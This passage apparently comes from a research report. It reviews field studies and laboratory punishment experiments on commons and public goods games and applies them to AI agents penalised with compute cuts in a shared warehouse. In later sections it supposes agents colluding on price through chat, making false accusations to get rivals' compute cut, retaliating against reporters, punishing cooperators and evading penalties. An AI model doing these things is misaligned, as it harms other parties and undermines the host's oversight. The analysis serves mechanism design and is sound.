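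Other communities also made allowances for need. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everybody in one of McKean's villages broke the rules of the commons, for example by cutting oversized trees at night. Witnesses kept quiet because they sympathised and expected the trouble to pass. In Shiwa, another Japanese village, a drought made stealing water both more tempting and more harmful to others. All the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over, which raised the chance of catching thieves without requiring ruinous penalties.

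### Tests on larger samples

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, analysed 91 studies that had evaluated Ostrom's principles, some only implicitly, and concluded that the evidence supported the principles well. Their conclusion concerns the principles as a set, so it does not show that graduated penalties work better than fixed ones.

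Tests of enforcement in forests have a similar limit, in that they do not show how penalties should be structured. Researchers had suggested more than 30 factors that might influence how communities manage a resource, but had seldom tested them on many cases. *Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (Gibson, Williams and Ostrom, 2005) concentrated on whether local people enforced the rules. *Forest commons and local enforcement* (Chhatre and Agrawal, 2008) used data from nine countries and found that forests were more likely to regenerate where local enforcement was stronger. This held after controlling for the size of the forest and the user group, the forest's importance for subsistence and trade, and joint work to improve it. The finding is good evidence that enforcement matters, though people may also guard a forest more closely when it is already recovering.

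In *Taking sanctioning seriously*, De Moor, Farjam and colleagues (2021) coded the written rules of 24 long-lived historical commons, some of which covered several centuries, and found that graduated sanctions were rare.

| | Netherlands | Spain | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of commons | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and rule changes that included a sanction | 42% | 45% | 79% |
| Graduated sanctions | 7% | 1% | 0% |
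| Sanctions that varied with the offender or the circumstances | 1% | 27% | 0% |

Graduated sanctions could be severe where they existed. In 1617 the Dutch common of Coevorden required owners to brand their animals before grazing them. An owner who didn't paid one daalder, then another if the animals were still unbranded eight days after a second warning. After a third warning the owner lost the animals. De Moor and colleagues conclude that commoners reserved graduated sanctions mainly for immediate threats to the resource.

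These results count against the idea that a lasting institution must have a written scale of graduated penalties. They are weaker evidence of what officials did in practice. Mula's bylaws set a maximum fine and left the amount to the judges, who charged repeat offenders more, so the graduation does not appear in the bylaws. Informal penalties are also rarely recorded in such documents.

De Moor and colleagues suggest that the English commons relied more on sanctions because manorial courts made their rules, while Dutch commoners made their own in assemblies and may have felt more responsible for them. But the English rules survive in court records and lists of penalties, which could also help explain why so many include a sanction. In a related study of Dutch commons, Forsman, De Moor and colleagues (2021) found that rules with sanctions were more frequent in the first half of a common's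 life than in the second. They infer that sanctions may have helped establish commons but were not key to keeping them going.

Ostrom and De Moor's group both chose institutions that had lasted. One long-lived common without graduated sanctions is enough to show that they are unnecessary, but a sample of survivors cannot show that they help. If 70% of surviving commons had graduated sanctions, 70% of those that collapsed might have had them too. Ostrom also examined some failures, but only a handful.

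The principles also tend to occur together. Valencia's farmers elected the officials, watched one another at the gates and had a cheap court, so nobody can tell how much of their compliance came from the way the fines were set. Ostrom argues that the principles work in combination. Separating their effects takes an experiment that varies only the penalty, as in the laboratory test described in collective-action.info's *Preventing overexploitation of common-pool resources with sanctioning* (2023).

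### From villages to agents

The one advantage of a compute cut over a water cut is that it is easier to reverse. A fruit tree left without water for long enough dies, and the family may lose its income for years. An agent that loses half its tokens for a day can resume work when the host restores them, even if some of its customers have had to wait. A host can therefore use a small compute cut as a first penalty, whereas irrigation communities mostly used cash fines.

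Villagers could not easily start over under another name. Japanese villages gave rights in the commons to households and recorded how many there were. A household could not split into two without permission, and a large one got no extra share. When heirs divided a membership share, some zanjeras made one person answerable for all the work owed on it. An operator can start ten agents as easily as one. The warehouse host could likewise give each operator a single compute allowance and make the operator answerable for all its agents.

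In Valencia, monitoring the neighbours takes almost no effort because the next farmer in line is already waiting by the canal. The warehouse could arrange something similar by showing its reservation log to the agent next in line for a slot, which would have reason to check whether the current holder meant to use it. A complete log would be better than a mounted guard because it would record every reservation. But the next agent in line would not see a misleading message sent privately between two other agents.

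Shame is harder to replace, because an agent may keep no record of its peers' disapproval or give it no weight. Forests News' *Institutions should facilitate local forest governance* reports that Ostrom was unprepared for the low penalties in forest communities, because she had earlier studied cities, where penalties were higher and offenders less likely to be caught. The forest communities responded to rule-breaking more often with disapproval than with heavy penalties. If the host copied Castellón's fines of a few pennies, it would copy only part of the punishment. Mula may be a better guide to formal penalties, since its farmers attached little stigma to stealing water.

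Mula's small first fines depended on farmers expecting to be there for years. Suppose a first theft costs 5 pesetas and a second costs 20. For a farmer who sees an even chance of needing to steal again, the expected cost of the first theft is 12.5 pesetas, which is the 5-peseta fine plus half of the 15 pesetas it adds to the next fine. An agent that exists for one task would count only the 5. Its operator may plan to use the platform for years, so the record of offences would have more effect if it covered all of the operator's agents.

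Ostrom's villagers also made many of their own rules and could change them if they were unfair or unworkable. They knew enough about one another to tell a desperate neighbour from a greedy one. The retailer's agent has no say in the warehouse's norms, and it needs only a few tokens to write a plea of hardship. The three companies could agree on the norms and the escalating compute cuts, and tell the host in advance which deliveries it must not interrupt. They would still have to decide who judges disputes. In Valencia, farmers who think a syndic has treated them unfairly can complain to the Thursday court and choose somebody else at the next election.

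## Punishment experiments with people

Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of a penalty in the field, but in a laboratory they can give some groups a way to punish and keep everything else the same. Most of these experiments use a public goods game, in which each player can keep money or pay it into a pot that benefits all players.

### One round of the game

Suppose four players have 20 tokens each. Each token put into a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor. The group receives 1.6 tokens in total, but the contributor gets back only 0.4 and would have earned more by keeping the token. A player who keeps their tokens while others contribute is a free rider.

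With punishment added, the players see what each of the others contributed and can spend 1 token to remove 3 from any of them. If three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three might each spend 2 tokens to punish the fourth, who would lose 18.

| What the players do | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |
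| Three contribute and nobody punishes | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| Three contribute and punish the fourth | 22 | 26 | 92 |
| All four contribute | 32 | – | 128 |

This penalty is large enough to deter, since the free rider ends with 26 tokens but would have had 32 by contributing. But it costs the group 24 tokens, 6 from the punishers and 18 from the free rider. If the free rider contributes from then on, the group earns 12 more tokens a round and makes up the loss in two rounds. Punishment can therefore raise cooperation and still leave the group poorer, so the experiments have to measure both cooperation and earnings.

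The game differs from a compute cut in two ways. The free rider's 18 tokens vanish, whereas a host could give withheld compute to other agents, so the group would lose only the 6 tokens spent on punishing. The free rider also starts the next round with a fresh 20 tokens, so punishment can't incapacitate anyone, and people who contribute more afterward do so by choice.

### What people do when they can punish

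*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) used a common-pool resource instead of a pot. Players in groups of eight repeatedly divided their tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that yielded less as the group put more into it. According to a summary of this line of experiments in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998), players with 25 tokens a round overused the resource so heavily that they made a slight loss on it.

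The researchers then let players pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine somebody 10 to 80 cents. Returns rose to 39% of the maximum, but the fees and fines cancelled the gain. Groups that could hold a single discussion before the fines became available reached 85% of the maximum, or 69% after the costs of punishing. Groups that had no fines but talked before every round reached 62%. In those discussions, players scolded whoever had broken the agreement, without knowing who it was, and the offender tended to return to the agreement.

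In a further experiment, six groups of experienced players could decide whether to have fines and how large they should be. Four groups agreed on a fine and on how much to invest. They reached 93% of the maximum, and players broke the agreement only 4% of the time. The two groups that made no agreement reached 56%. The gap between the groups probably overstates the benefit of setting their own rules, since the groups that agreed may have been more cooperative to begin with.

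*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) made punishment a standard part of the public goods game. In the experiment, 112 students played the game described above, with four players, 20 tokens and a return of 0.4, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some groups stayed together and others changed members every round. Players punished by assigning points, each of which removed a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten cost 30.

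| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Much of this effect came from the threat alone. In the sessions that began without punishment, contributions jumped in the first round after the researchers introduced it, before anyone had lost a token. Some of that jump could have come from starting a new game, but contributions also dropped immediately in the sessions where the researchers removed punishment. Being punished also raised contributions. In the fixed groups, when players who had held something back were punished, they raised their contribution in the next round in 89% of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average.

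People punished even when they had nothing to gain from it. Fehr and Gächter ran extra sessions in which no two players met twice, so if punishment made a free rider contribute more, only people other than the punisher could benefit. Players punished much as before. The researchers attributed this to anger. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting somebody who had contributed 2 while the rest of the group gave 14 to 18. The median answer was 6 on a seven-point scale of anger and annoyance.

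That makes the result harder to apply to AI agents. Some members of these groups were angry enough to pay to enforce the norm, which largely solved the problem of second-order free-riding. If the haulier's agent doesn't have this motive, it may report the hoarder only when its operator has told it to or when it gains at least as much as it loses by reporting.

### Whether the group ends up richer

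Fehr and Gächter found that punishment cut earnings by roughly 40% in the first round, when players were still punishing heavily. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it by the fourth round, and groups with changing members did by the ninth. In the last round, punishment raised earnings by about 20% in fixed groups and 10% in changing ones.

Longer games give groups more time to recover the early losses from punishment. Gächter, Renner and Sefton, in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), compared games of 10 and 50 rounds and found that punishment clearly raised net earnings in the longer game. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) reports a similar pattern. Groups that could punish earned less in the early rounds than groups that could only express disapproval, but their earnings then rose steadily.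 Earnings stayed level where players expressed disapproval privately and fell where they did so publicly. A platform where the same agents meet for months is more like the long games. If most agents exist for only one task, punishment may bring only the early losses, unless the operators learn from them.

The strength of the penalty also matters. In *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments* (2008), Nikiforakis and Normann varied how much a punisher could remove for each unit spent, from 1 to 4. Contributions rose with each step. When punishment was weak, cooperation still declined and groups ended up worse off than with no punishment. Groups under strong punishment contributed almost everything and earned more. This fits the condition (p − f)L > G, in which a penalty below the threshold leaves everyone worse off without deterring anyone.

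In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) tested whether punishing others benefits the punisher. The 104 participants played a repeated game in pairs, with a 75% chance of continuing after each round. A player could cooperate, paying 1 unit to give the partner 2 (or 3 in a second version), or defect, gaining 1 at the partner's expense. In half the sessions, a player could instead punish, paying 1 to take 4 from the partner.

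The option to punish raised cooperation from 21% of decisions to 52% in the first version and from 43% to 60% in the second. Average earnings did not change significantly in either. The highest earners rarely punished, and in the first version the top five never did. The highest earners tended to respond to a defection by defecting, while the lowest earners responded by punishing.

*When Punishment Pays* argues that this result comes from the experiment's design. With two players, refusing to cooperate already hurts the offender, so paying extra to punish is a waste. In a larger group, a player who stops contributing hurts everyone, including the members who did their share, and only punishment can single out the offender. Dreber's players also had to give up cooperating in any round in which they punished. The objection seems right for a warehouse with many agents. But if the haulier's and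 retailer's agents deal mainly with each other, the haulier's agent could stop swapping slots with the retailer's, and a compute cut might add little.

In two-player games, a stronger punisher doesn't necessarily do better. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) paired strong players with weak ones in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating when their partner cooperated. Adding punishment brought no further benefit and sometimes provoked retaliation. A host is much stronger than any agent on its platform, but unlike these strong players, it doesn't have to be playing the game.

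### The settings in which punishment helps or harms

These experiments produced different results on earnings partly because they used different games. One had four players and ten rounds, another had pairs and an unknown number of rounds, and each changed only one or two things at a time. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features at once. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played 1 to 30 rounds. In some groups, members could chat, see one another's earnings or reward one another. The cost and strength of punishment also varied.

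The experiment had 7,100 online participants, who made 147,618 decisions under 360 conditions. Each condition with punishment was paired with one that was identical except that nobody could punish. The researchers first ran 320 conditions once each, to cover as many kinds of game as possible. They then drew 20 new pairs of conditions at random and ran each condition 8 to 12 times, to test their findings from the first set.

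Punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had in the first set, and from 74% to 82% in the second. To compare earnings across such different games, the researchers used a scale on which 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. On average, punishment lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first set and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, where the drop just missed statistical significance.

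The effect of punishment varied widely between games. In the first set, where the researchers grouped similar games together to get usable estimates, it ranged from a 44% loss (0.78 to 0.44) to a 43% gain (0.56 to 0.80). In the second set, where the estimates were more precise, it ranged from a 44% loss to a 29% gain. The true range is probably narrower. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the variation in effects came from real differences between the games, and the largest and smallest of twenty noisy estimates are probably partly due to chance.

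The researchers also trained a statistical model on the first set and used it to predict earnings with punishment in the 20 new games from each game's features and its earnings without punishment. The model's predictions accounted for 53% of the variation, compared with 2% for the averaged guesses of 53 academics and 5% for those of 500 laypeople. None of the 553 people predicted better than the model. This gives operators some reason to doubt their own confidence that a new penalty will suit a platform.

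To find out which features mattered, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

| Feature | Increase in prediction error when shuffled | How it affects earnings under punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Players can chat | 60% | Raises them |
| Tokens start in the pot and players withdraw them | 18% | Raises them if players can contribute part of their tokens, lowers them if it is all or nothing |
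| Number of rounds | 11.5% | More rounds help only if players can chat |
| Players can also reward one another | 4.6% | Raises them |
| Amount removed per coin spent on punishing | Almost none | No clear effect |

Showing players one another's earnings also mattered, mostly because it changed the effect of other features. Longer games helped groups that could chat, but less so when earnings were visible. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that people may lose interest in enforcing a norm when they see free riders earning more, or may fear being identified and facing retaliation. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

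The last row of the table is surprising given Nikiforakis and Normann's result. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the strength of a penalty may matter less than the setting, or that their model may have picked up chance patterns in the first set of games. Their players also had less room to improve, since they contributed 73% without punishment, about twice the share in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups. Nikiforakis and Normann changed only the penalty, so their experiment is better evidence that a very weak penalty fails. But it doesn't show that a penalty already strong enough to deter should be made stronger.

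Chat also mattered in much earlier experiments by Ostrom and colleagues, where a single discussion turned fines from a waste into a benefit. Discussion may let people settle what the norm is and who deserves punishment, so that they punish less often and more accurately. The retailer, the haulier and the furniture maker could get much of this benefit by agreeing beforehand on what counts as hoarding. It is less clear that letting their agents talk freely would do the same, because the agents could also use the discussion to agree on a price.

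All these participants came from two online recruitment platforms, and Alsobay and colleagues note that earlier studies found large differences between populations. If changing a game's rules can reverse the effect of punishment among similar people, these results are a poor basis for predicting its exact effect among language models.

### Exclusion and partial penalties

Exclusion resembles a compute cut more closely than these fines do. In *Cooperation under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (2005), Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman let groups vote to expel members. Players raised their contributions to nearly everything they had, and their groups earned significantly more than groups that could not expel anyone.

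Unlike a fine, expulsion deprives the group of whatever the member would have contributed later. In the four-player game above, three full contributors end with 24 tokens each whether they expel a complete free rider or put up with one. If they expel somebody who was contributing 10 tokens, each of them loses 4 tokens a round. In *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good* (2010), by Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero, groups also voted on whom to exclude, and average earnings rose even though the groups shrank.

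A formal exclusion rule adds little where people already refuse to help offenders. *Reciprocity and exclusion in informal financial institutions* tested such a rule in a game based on savings clubs, whose members take turns to receive what the others pay in. Barring members from paying anybody who had not paid them did not significantly change contributions. Without the rule, members already gave almost nothing to non-contributors, at an average rate of 0.04, compared with at least 0.33 for others. They could withhold money at no cost to themselves and without a host to enforce it.

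Expulsion is the most severe compute sanction, and these experiments don't test milder ones. A player given half the usual tokens would resemble an agent on half its compute budget much more closely than an expelled player does. That player would also have less to contribute to the pot, so the penalty would directly reduce cooperation even if it made the player more willing to cooperate.

The experiments show that people punish worse offenses more heavily even when no rule requires it. In Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, a player who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which removed about two-thirds of that round's earnings. Each further token of shortfall brought about 0.4 more points. Players who contributed about the average received very few. This pattern gave free riders a reason to contribute a little more even if they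 were unwilling to contribute everything, which is the marginal deterrence that Stigler described.

Penalties that grow with repetition require a way to recognise repeat offenders. Fehr and Gächter deliberately prevented this by shuffling the order in which contributions appeared on the screen. Their groups still reached almost full cooperation, which suggests that a record of past offences isn't always necessary. But the result doesn't show that a record would be useless, because players could see every offence as it happened and respond in the same round.

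### Punishing on uncertain evidence

In all the public goods games so far, players knew exactly what the others had contributed. Suppose that in the four-player game everyone contributes everything, but each player has a 10% chance of appearing to have contributed nothing. If the other three each spend 2 tokens punishing every apparent offence, there will be an average of 0.4 mistaken punishments a round. Each costs the group 24 tokens, so the errors cost 9.6 a round. The penalty still deters free riding, because a real free rider always loses 18 tokens and an innocent player loses 1.8 on average. Free riding therefore adds 16.2 to a player's expected loss and gains only 12. But mistaken punishments use up most of the 12 tokens a round that the group gains when one free rider starts contributing.

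Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), tested what people do when information about contributions is unreliable. Players still punished readily even when they had little idea who had contributed. Once the errors in that information were more than trivial, punishment no longer produced high contributions, and groups earned less than they would have without it.

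In *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment* (2012), Ambrus and Greiner ran 50-round games in which a contribution had a 10% chance of showing up as no contribution. When information was accurate, stronger punishment raised net earnings. With the errors, punishment of ordinary strength lowered net earnings even in the long run. Severe punishment raised cooperation enough to offset its costs, leaving groups about as well off as with no punishment.

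A host that reallocates withheld compute would lose less from such errors. In the example, the loss would fall from 9.6 tokens a round to 2.4, because the 18 tokens taken from each innocent player would go to others. The innocent player would be no better off, and might have less reason to keep complying. The host's log of reservations is about as accurate as the information in the error-free games, but its evidence about misleading messages is less accurate. When information is this poor, Grechenig and colleagues suggest ruling out sanctions altogether, for example by setting a high standard of proof.

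## When people punish cooperators or take revenge

When information was unreliable, players punished innocent people by mistake. Some players also punish people they can see have cooperated, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Others retaliate against whoever punished them. Either could happen on a platform where agents help decide whether a competitor loses compute.

### Antisocial punishment in 16 cities

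Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public goods game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. The payoffs and penalties matched the four-player example above, and groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Players saw what each member contributed but not who punished them.

The researchers counted punishment as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. This definition is broad, because a player who contributed 5 tokens and punished someone else who contributed 5 may only have wanted that person to contribute more.

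Students in all 16 cities punished free riders, and the cities differed only slightly in how harshly. Antisocial punishment varied much more: it was very rare in some cities, while in others students punished people who had matched or exceeded their own contribution as harshly as free riders. The table lists the cities from least to most antisocial punishment.

| City | Average contribution without punishment (out of 20) | With punishment |
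|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

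Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions (the rank correlation was −0.90, where −1 means the two rankings are exact opposites). A possible reason, based on the condition (p − f)L > G, is that antisocial punishment raises f, the chance of a penalty despite complying, so a free rider gains less by reforming. Low contributors did respond less to each point of punishment they received in cities with more antisocial punishment.

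Antisocial punishment is unlikely to explain the whole gap between cities. Cities where students later punished cooperators most also tended to have lower contributions in the first round, before any punishment. Those students may have expected antisocial punishment or been less inclined to cooperate anyway. Comparing groups within the same city removes some of this doubt. Among groups with the same first-round contributions, each extra point of antisocial punishment went with about 1.3 fewer tokens contributed per player in later rounds, and each extra point of punishment for free riding went with about 0.5 more.

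Herrmann and colleagues also compared the students' behaviour with two measures of their countries. The first, norms of civic cooperation, came from surveys that asked how justifiable people found tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The second rated the rule of law, including the quality of the police, the courts and contract enforcement. Antisocial punishment was harsher where civic norms or the rule of law were weaker.

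This finding rests on very few countries. Every student in a country has the same score for the rule of law, so the 1,120 students in 16 cities provide at most 16 independent observations, and two of the cities are in Switzerland. The statistical tests treated each group of four as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Countries with a weak rule of law also differ from the others in many ways, and antisocial punishment was correlated with several of these differences, including how individualist the society is. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports that the economist Herbert Gintis linked the pattern to democracy, but China, which had little antisocial punishment, does not fit. The correlations give a reason to doubt that peer punishment can replace reliable formal enforcement, since the two seemed to work best together, but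 they do not show that better courts would stop people from punishing cooperators.

Later work found that the harm from antisocial punishment depends on the game. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) found the same damage to cooperation in southern Europe when players paid into an ordinary shared pot. But when the lowest contribution determined what the whole group received, punishment raised contributions substantially and left people better off.

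### Retaliation and feuds

Retaliation makes punishing more expensive. Suppose a player spends 2 tokens to take 6 from a free rider, and a quarter of free riders retaliate in the same way. The punisher's expected loss rises from 2 tokens to 3.5.

Nikos Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games*, tested how revenge affects cooperation. After the usual round of punishment, players learned who had punished them and could punish that person back. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment.

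Nikiforakis (2004), an early version of the paper, has detailed figures for groups that changed members every round. Players used only 136 of 1,080 opportunities to punish. When they retaliated, 55% assigned as many points as they had received and 13% assigned more. By the last round, the average contribution was 3.1 tokens out of 20, compared with 1.8 without punishment. In a control session where nobody could retaliate, the average was 9.3, though that session had only 12 players.

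Nikiforakis's players could retaliate only once, and only within the same round. In *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011) let people keep punishing one another for as long as they wanted and could afford to. When feuds could continue from one round to the next, people punished much less, and their cooperation and earnings fell further and further behind those of groups where nobody could retaliate.

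Engelmann and Nikiforakis then ran a longer game, with 120 students and 30 rounds, to see whether punishment would eventually pay off. *In the long-run we are all dead* (2012) compared groups without punishment, groups with one anonymous punishment stage per round, and groups with open-ended punishment in which everyone could see who had punished whom.

| | Average contribution, rounds 16–30 | Average earnings, rounds 1–15 | Average earnings, rounds 16–30 |
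|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.5 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
| One anonymous stage | 14.8 | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Open-ended, with fixed identities | 12.5 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

Groups with open-ended punishment still contributed far more than groups without it, but some members kept feuding, so the cost of punishment did not fall over time. These groups did not earn significantly more than groups that could not punish. Their earnings also did not differ significantly from those of groups with the other form of punishment, though there were only ten groups of each kind.

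Feuds are more likely when people disagree about what the norm requires. In *Normative conflict and feuds* (2012), Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening let some players benefit more than others from the same pot, so players could reasonably disagree about how much each should contribute. Punishment was then much more likely to start a feud, and the cost of feuding cancelled out the gains from cooperation. The warehouse has the same problem if a large retailer and a small furniture maker disagree about what number of slots is fair.

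The possibility of retaliation does not always reduce cooperation. Andrighetto et al. gave players fixed identities, so each could follow the others' behaviour over time. They found no sign that retaliation lowered cooperation compared with earlier experiments without it. Contributions and earnings depended mainly on whether the players could communicate.

The most recent test again found that punishment had a weak effect. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) had 336 students play 15 rounds of a public goods game, some alone and some in teams of three that decided together. When players could retaliate, the option to punish did not significantly raise contributions or earnings for individuals or teams. People who enforced the norm by punishing low contributors met about as much retaliation as people who punished high contributors.

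### Why people punish cooperators

Revenge is the best-documented explanation. Across the 16 cities as a whole, students who had received more punishment in one round inflicted more antisocial punishment in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but could guess that it was a high contributor, since high contributors had most reason to punish free riders. Some of the cooperators they punished must have done nothing to them. Revenge doesn't explain everything, however, since the link was strong in seven cities, weak in two and not significant in the other seven.

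Teams in Kamei and Tabero's experiment chatted for a minute before each decision. According to the chat logs, teams tended to retaliate when members were angry about a punishment. The analysis left out motives that its two coders could not identify consistently, so it may have missed some calculated retaliation. Nikiforakis concluded that retaliation was partly strategic.

Rivalry is another explanation. A player who spends 1 token to remove 3 from somebody else gains 2 tokens relative to the target. Someone who mainly wants to finish ahead could therefore punish anybody, including people who contributed the same amount.

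Some people may also dislike those whose generosity makes them look bad. A player who contributes 5 tokens looks selfish beside one who contributes 20. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* tested 1,762 adults in 15 varied populations, using different games, and found that people in several populations were willing to punish excessive generosity. Herrmann and colleagues mention related motives, such as suspicion of people who seem too generous and a wish for everyone to behave alike.

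Finally, some antisocial punishment probably happens because players misjudge or mis-click. But careless mistakes would not become more common after a player had been punished, and they seem unlikely to explain such large differences between cities.

### A model in which everyone can punish

Many evolutionary models rule out antisocial punishment by letting only cooperators punish and only free riders be punished. *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) removes this restriction. Players in its model can contribute, free ride, or opt out for a small fixed payoff. Strategies with higher payoffs spread through the population.

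Without punishment, no type stays dominant. Free riders displace cooperators, because they share the pot without contributing. Loners, who opt out for a fixed payment, displace free riders, because a group in which nobody contributes earns less than that payment. Cooperators then displace loners, because a cooperating group earns more. On average across 100,000 random sets of payoffs, 34% of the population cooperated.

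Cooperation rose to 87% when cooperators could punish free riders and no other punishment was allowed, but fell back to 34% when any type could punish any other. Each type did best by punishing whichever type would otherwise displace it, so punishment protected the type that was already established. Loners punished cooperators, and free riders punished loners.

Rand and Nowak then tested two predictions on people recruited online. As predicted, people who preferred to opt out contributed less when they had to play, and punished high contributors more. Whether these loners do most of the antisocial punishment is disputed, since free riders did most of it in other experiments. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, also allowed every strategy. They found that coordinated punishment could emerge, but that antisocial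 and opportunistic players limited its stability.

### Which motives an AI agent could have

Agents can be rivals without having emotions. If the retailer and the haulier compete for the same slots, the retailer's agent gains whenever the haulier's agent can do less, whether or not the haulier broke a rule. The incentive to get a rival punished is stronger if the host gives withheld compute to other agents. Suppose the host takes 1,000 credits from an agent and splits them equally between two rivals. If each earns a net 0.2 per credit, each gains 100. If a false accusation costs 20 to prepare and succeeds 30% of the time, the accuser gains 10 on average. The host could remove this extra incentive by giving the credits to agents that played no part in the case.

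Competition can lead people to punish those who have done their share. In an experiment reported in *Managerial bonuses and subordinate mistreatment* (2019), Nikiforakis, Oechssler and Shah had managers compete for a large bonus that depended partly on how hard their subordinates worked. The bonus made managers more than twice as likely to punish subordinates who had made a fair effort. This did not happen when managers could share the bonus with their subordinates, most of whom then worked as hard as possible. An agent whose operator rewards it for beating competitors might also punish agents that have done their share.

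Retaliation could also be a calculated choice for an agent. If the retailer's agent retaliates against the haulier's agent after every report, it can expect fewer reports. This works only if the agents will meet again and the haulier's agent, or its operator, keeps a record of what happened. Angry revenge after a single meeting depends much more on human emotion. A language model might imitate it because it learned from text in which people take revenge, but the experiments with students cannot show whether it would.

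Resentment of do-gooders is also largely emotional, but agents can have a strategic reason to punish cooperators. If the host judges hoarding against the average agent, an agent that releases its unused slots early makes all the others look worse, so they would gain if it lost some compute. Agents can also punish cooperators by mistake, because an agent can misread a log as easily as a player can misjudge a contribution.

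### Safeguards and the support for them

People resent punishment less when it comes from someone the offence did not harm. In *Experimental evidence shows that ulterior motive attribution drives counter-punishment* (2023), Munoz and Nikiforakis compared the same penalty from a victim and from an unaffected third party. People were 66% more likely to retaliate against the victim, whom they more often suspected of wanting revenge. That supports having the host impose compute cuts, provided it does not compete with the agents. But third parties also need protection. In *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (2014), Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis found that many people retaliated against third parties, and that the threat of this made third parties much less willing to punish. Agents are less able to intimidate the host if they cannot reduce its compute.

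Engelmann and Nikiforakis's long game offers some support for closing off retaliation and for keeping punishers anonymous. It cannot separate the effects of the two, because the same groups had a single punishment stage and hidden identities. Anonymity also has a drawback. Students in the 16 cities who could not identify their punishers seem to have taken revenge on likely suspects. In a warehouse with three agents, the retailer's agent could infer that an anonymous report came from one of the other two. Requiring the host to check every accusation against its own log would protect the suspects better than hiding names.

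Theory supports such an evidence requirement more than experiments with people do. Rand and Nowak's 87% figure depended on a rule that only free riders could be punished, and a host that acts only on proven violations comes close to following that rule. The requirement would stop an agent from cutting a rival's compute merely because the rival was doing well, but it would not help if the host misread the evidence.

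*Covenants before the swords* (Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair, 2021) found that discussing the norm helps even when members benefit unequally from cooperation. Groups that could both talk and punish cooperated more and earned more than groups that could do only one. But groups that had already been punishing one another were much less likely to reach an agreement. Agents should therefore try to agree on what counts as hoarding before the first compute cut.

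A penalty should also fit what people consider reasonable. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) studied a game in which punishment reduced the resources a player had in later rounds, as a compute cut would and the usual game does not. From the start, players seemed to share an understanding of when and how to punish. A group's initial contributions strongly predicted its overall success only when punishment was not possible. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) asked bystanders to judge punishments in another experiment, and the bystanders too favoured retaliation when the original punishment was harsh. An operator who thinks a cut is excessive may likewise find others willing to help its agent get round it.

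## Experiments in which AI agents must pay for their own computation

A compute cut can deter an agent only if the agent acts to avoid running short. Since 2025, several research groups have studied this behavior in simulated worlds where language-model agents have to earn the resource they spend. Agents in these worlds ran out because they spent more than they earned or failed to top up in time, not as a penalty for breaking a norm. The experiments therefore show how agents manage a scarce resource, but not whether they would follow a rule to keep it.

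### The Energy Society

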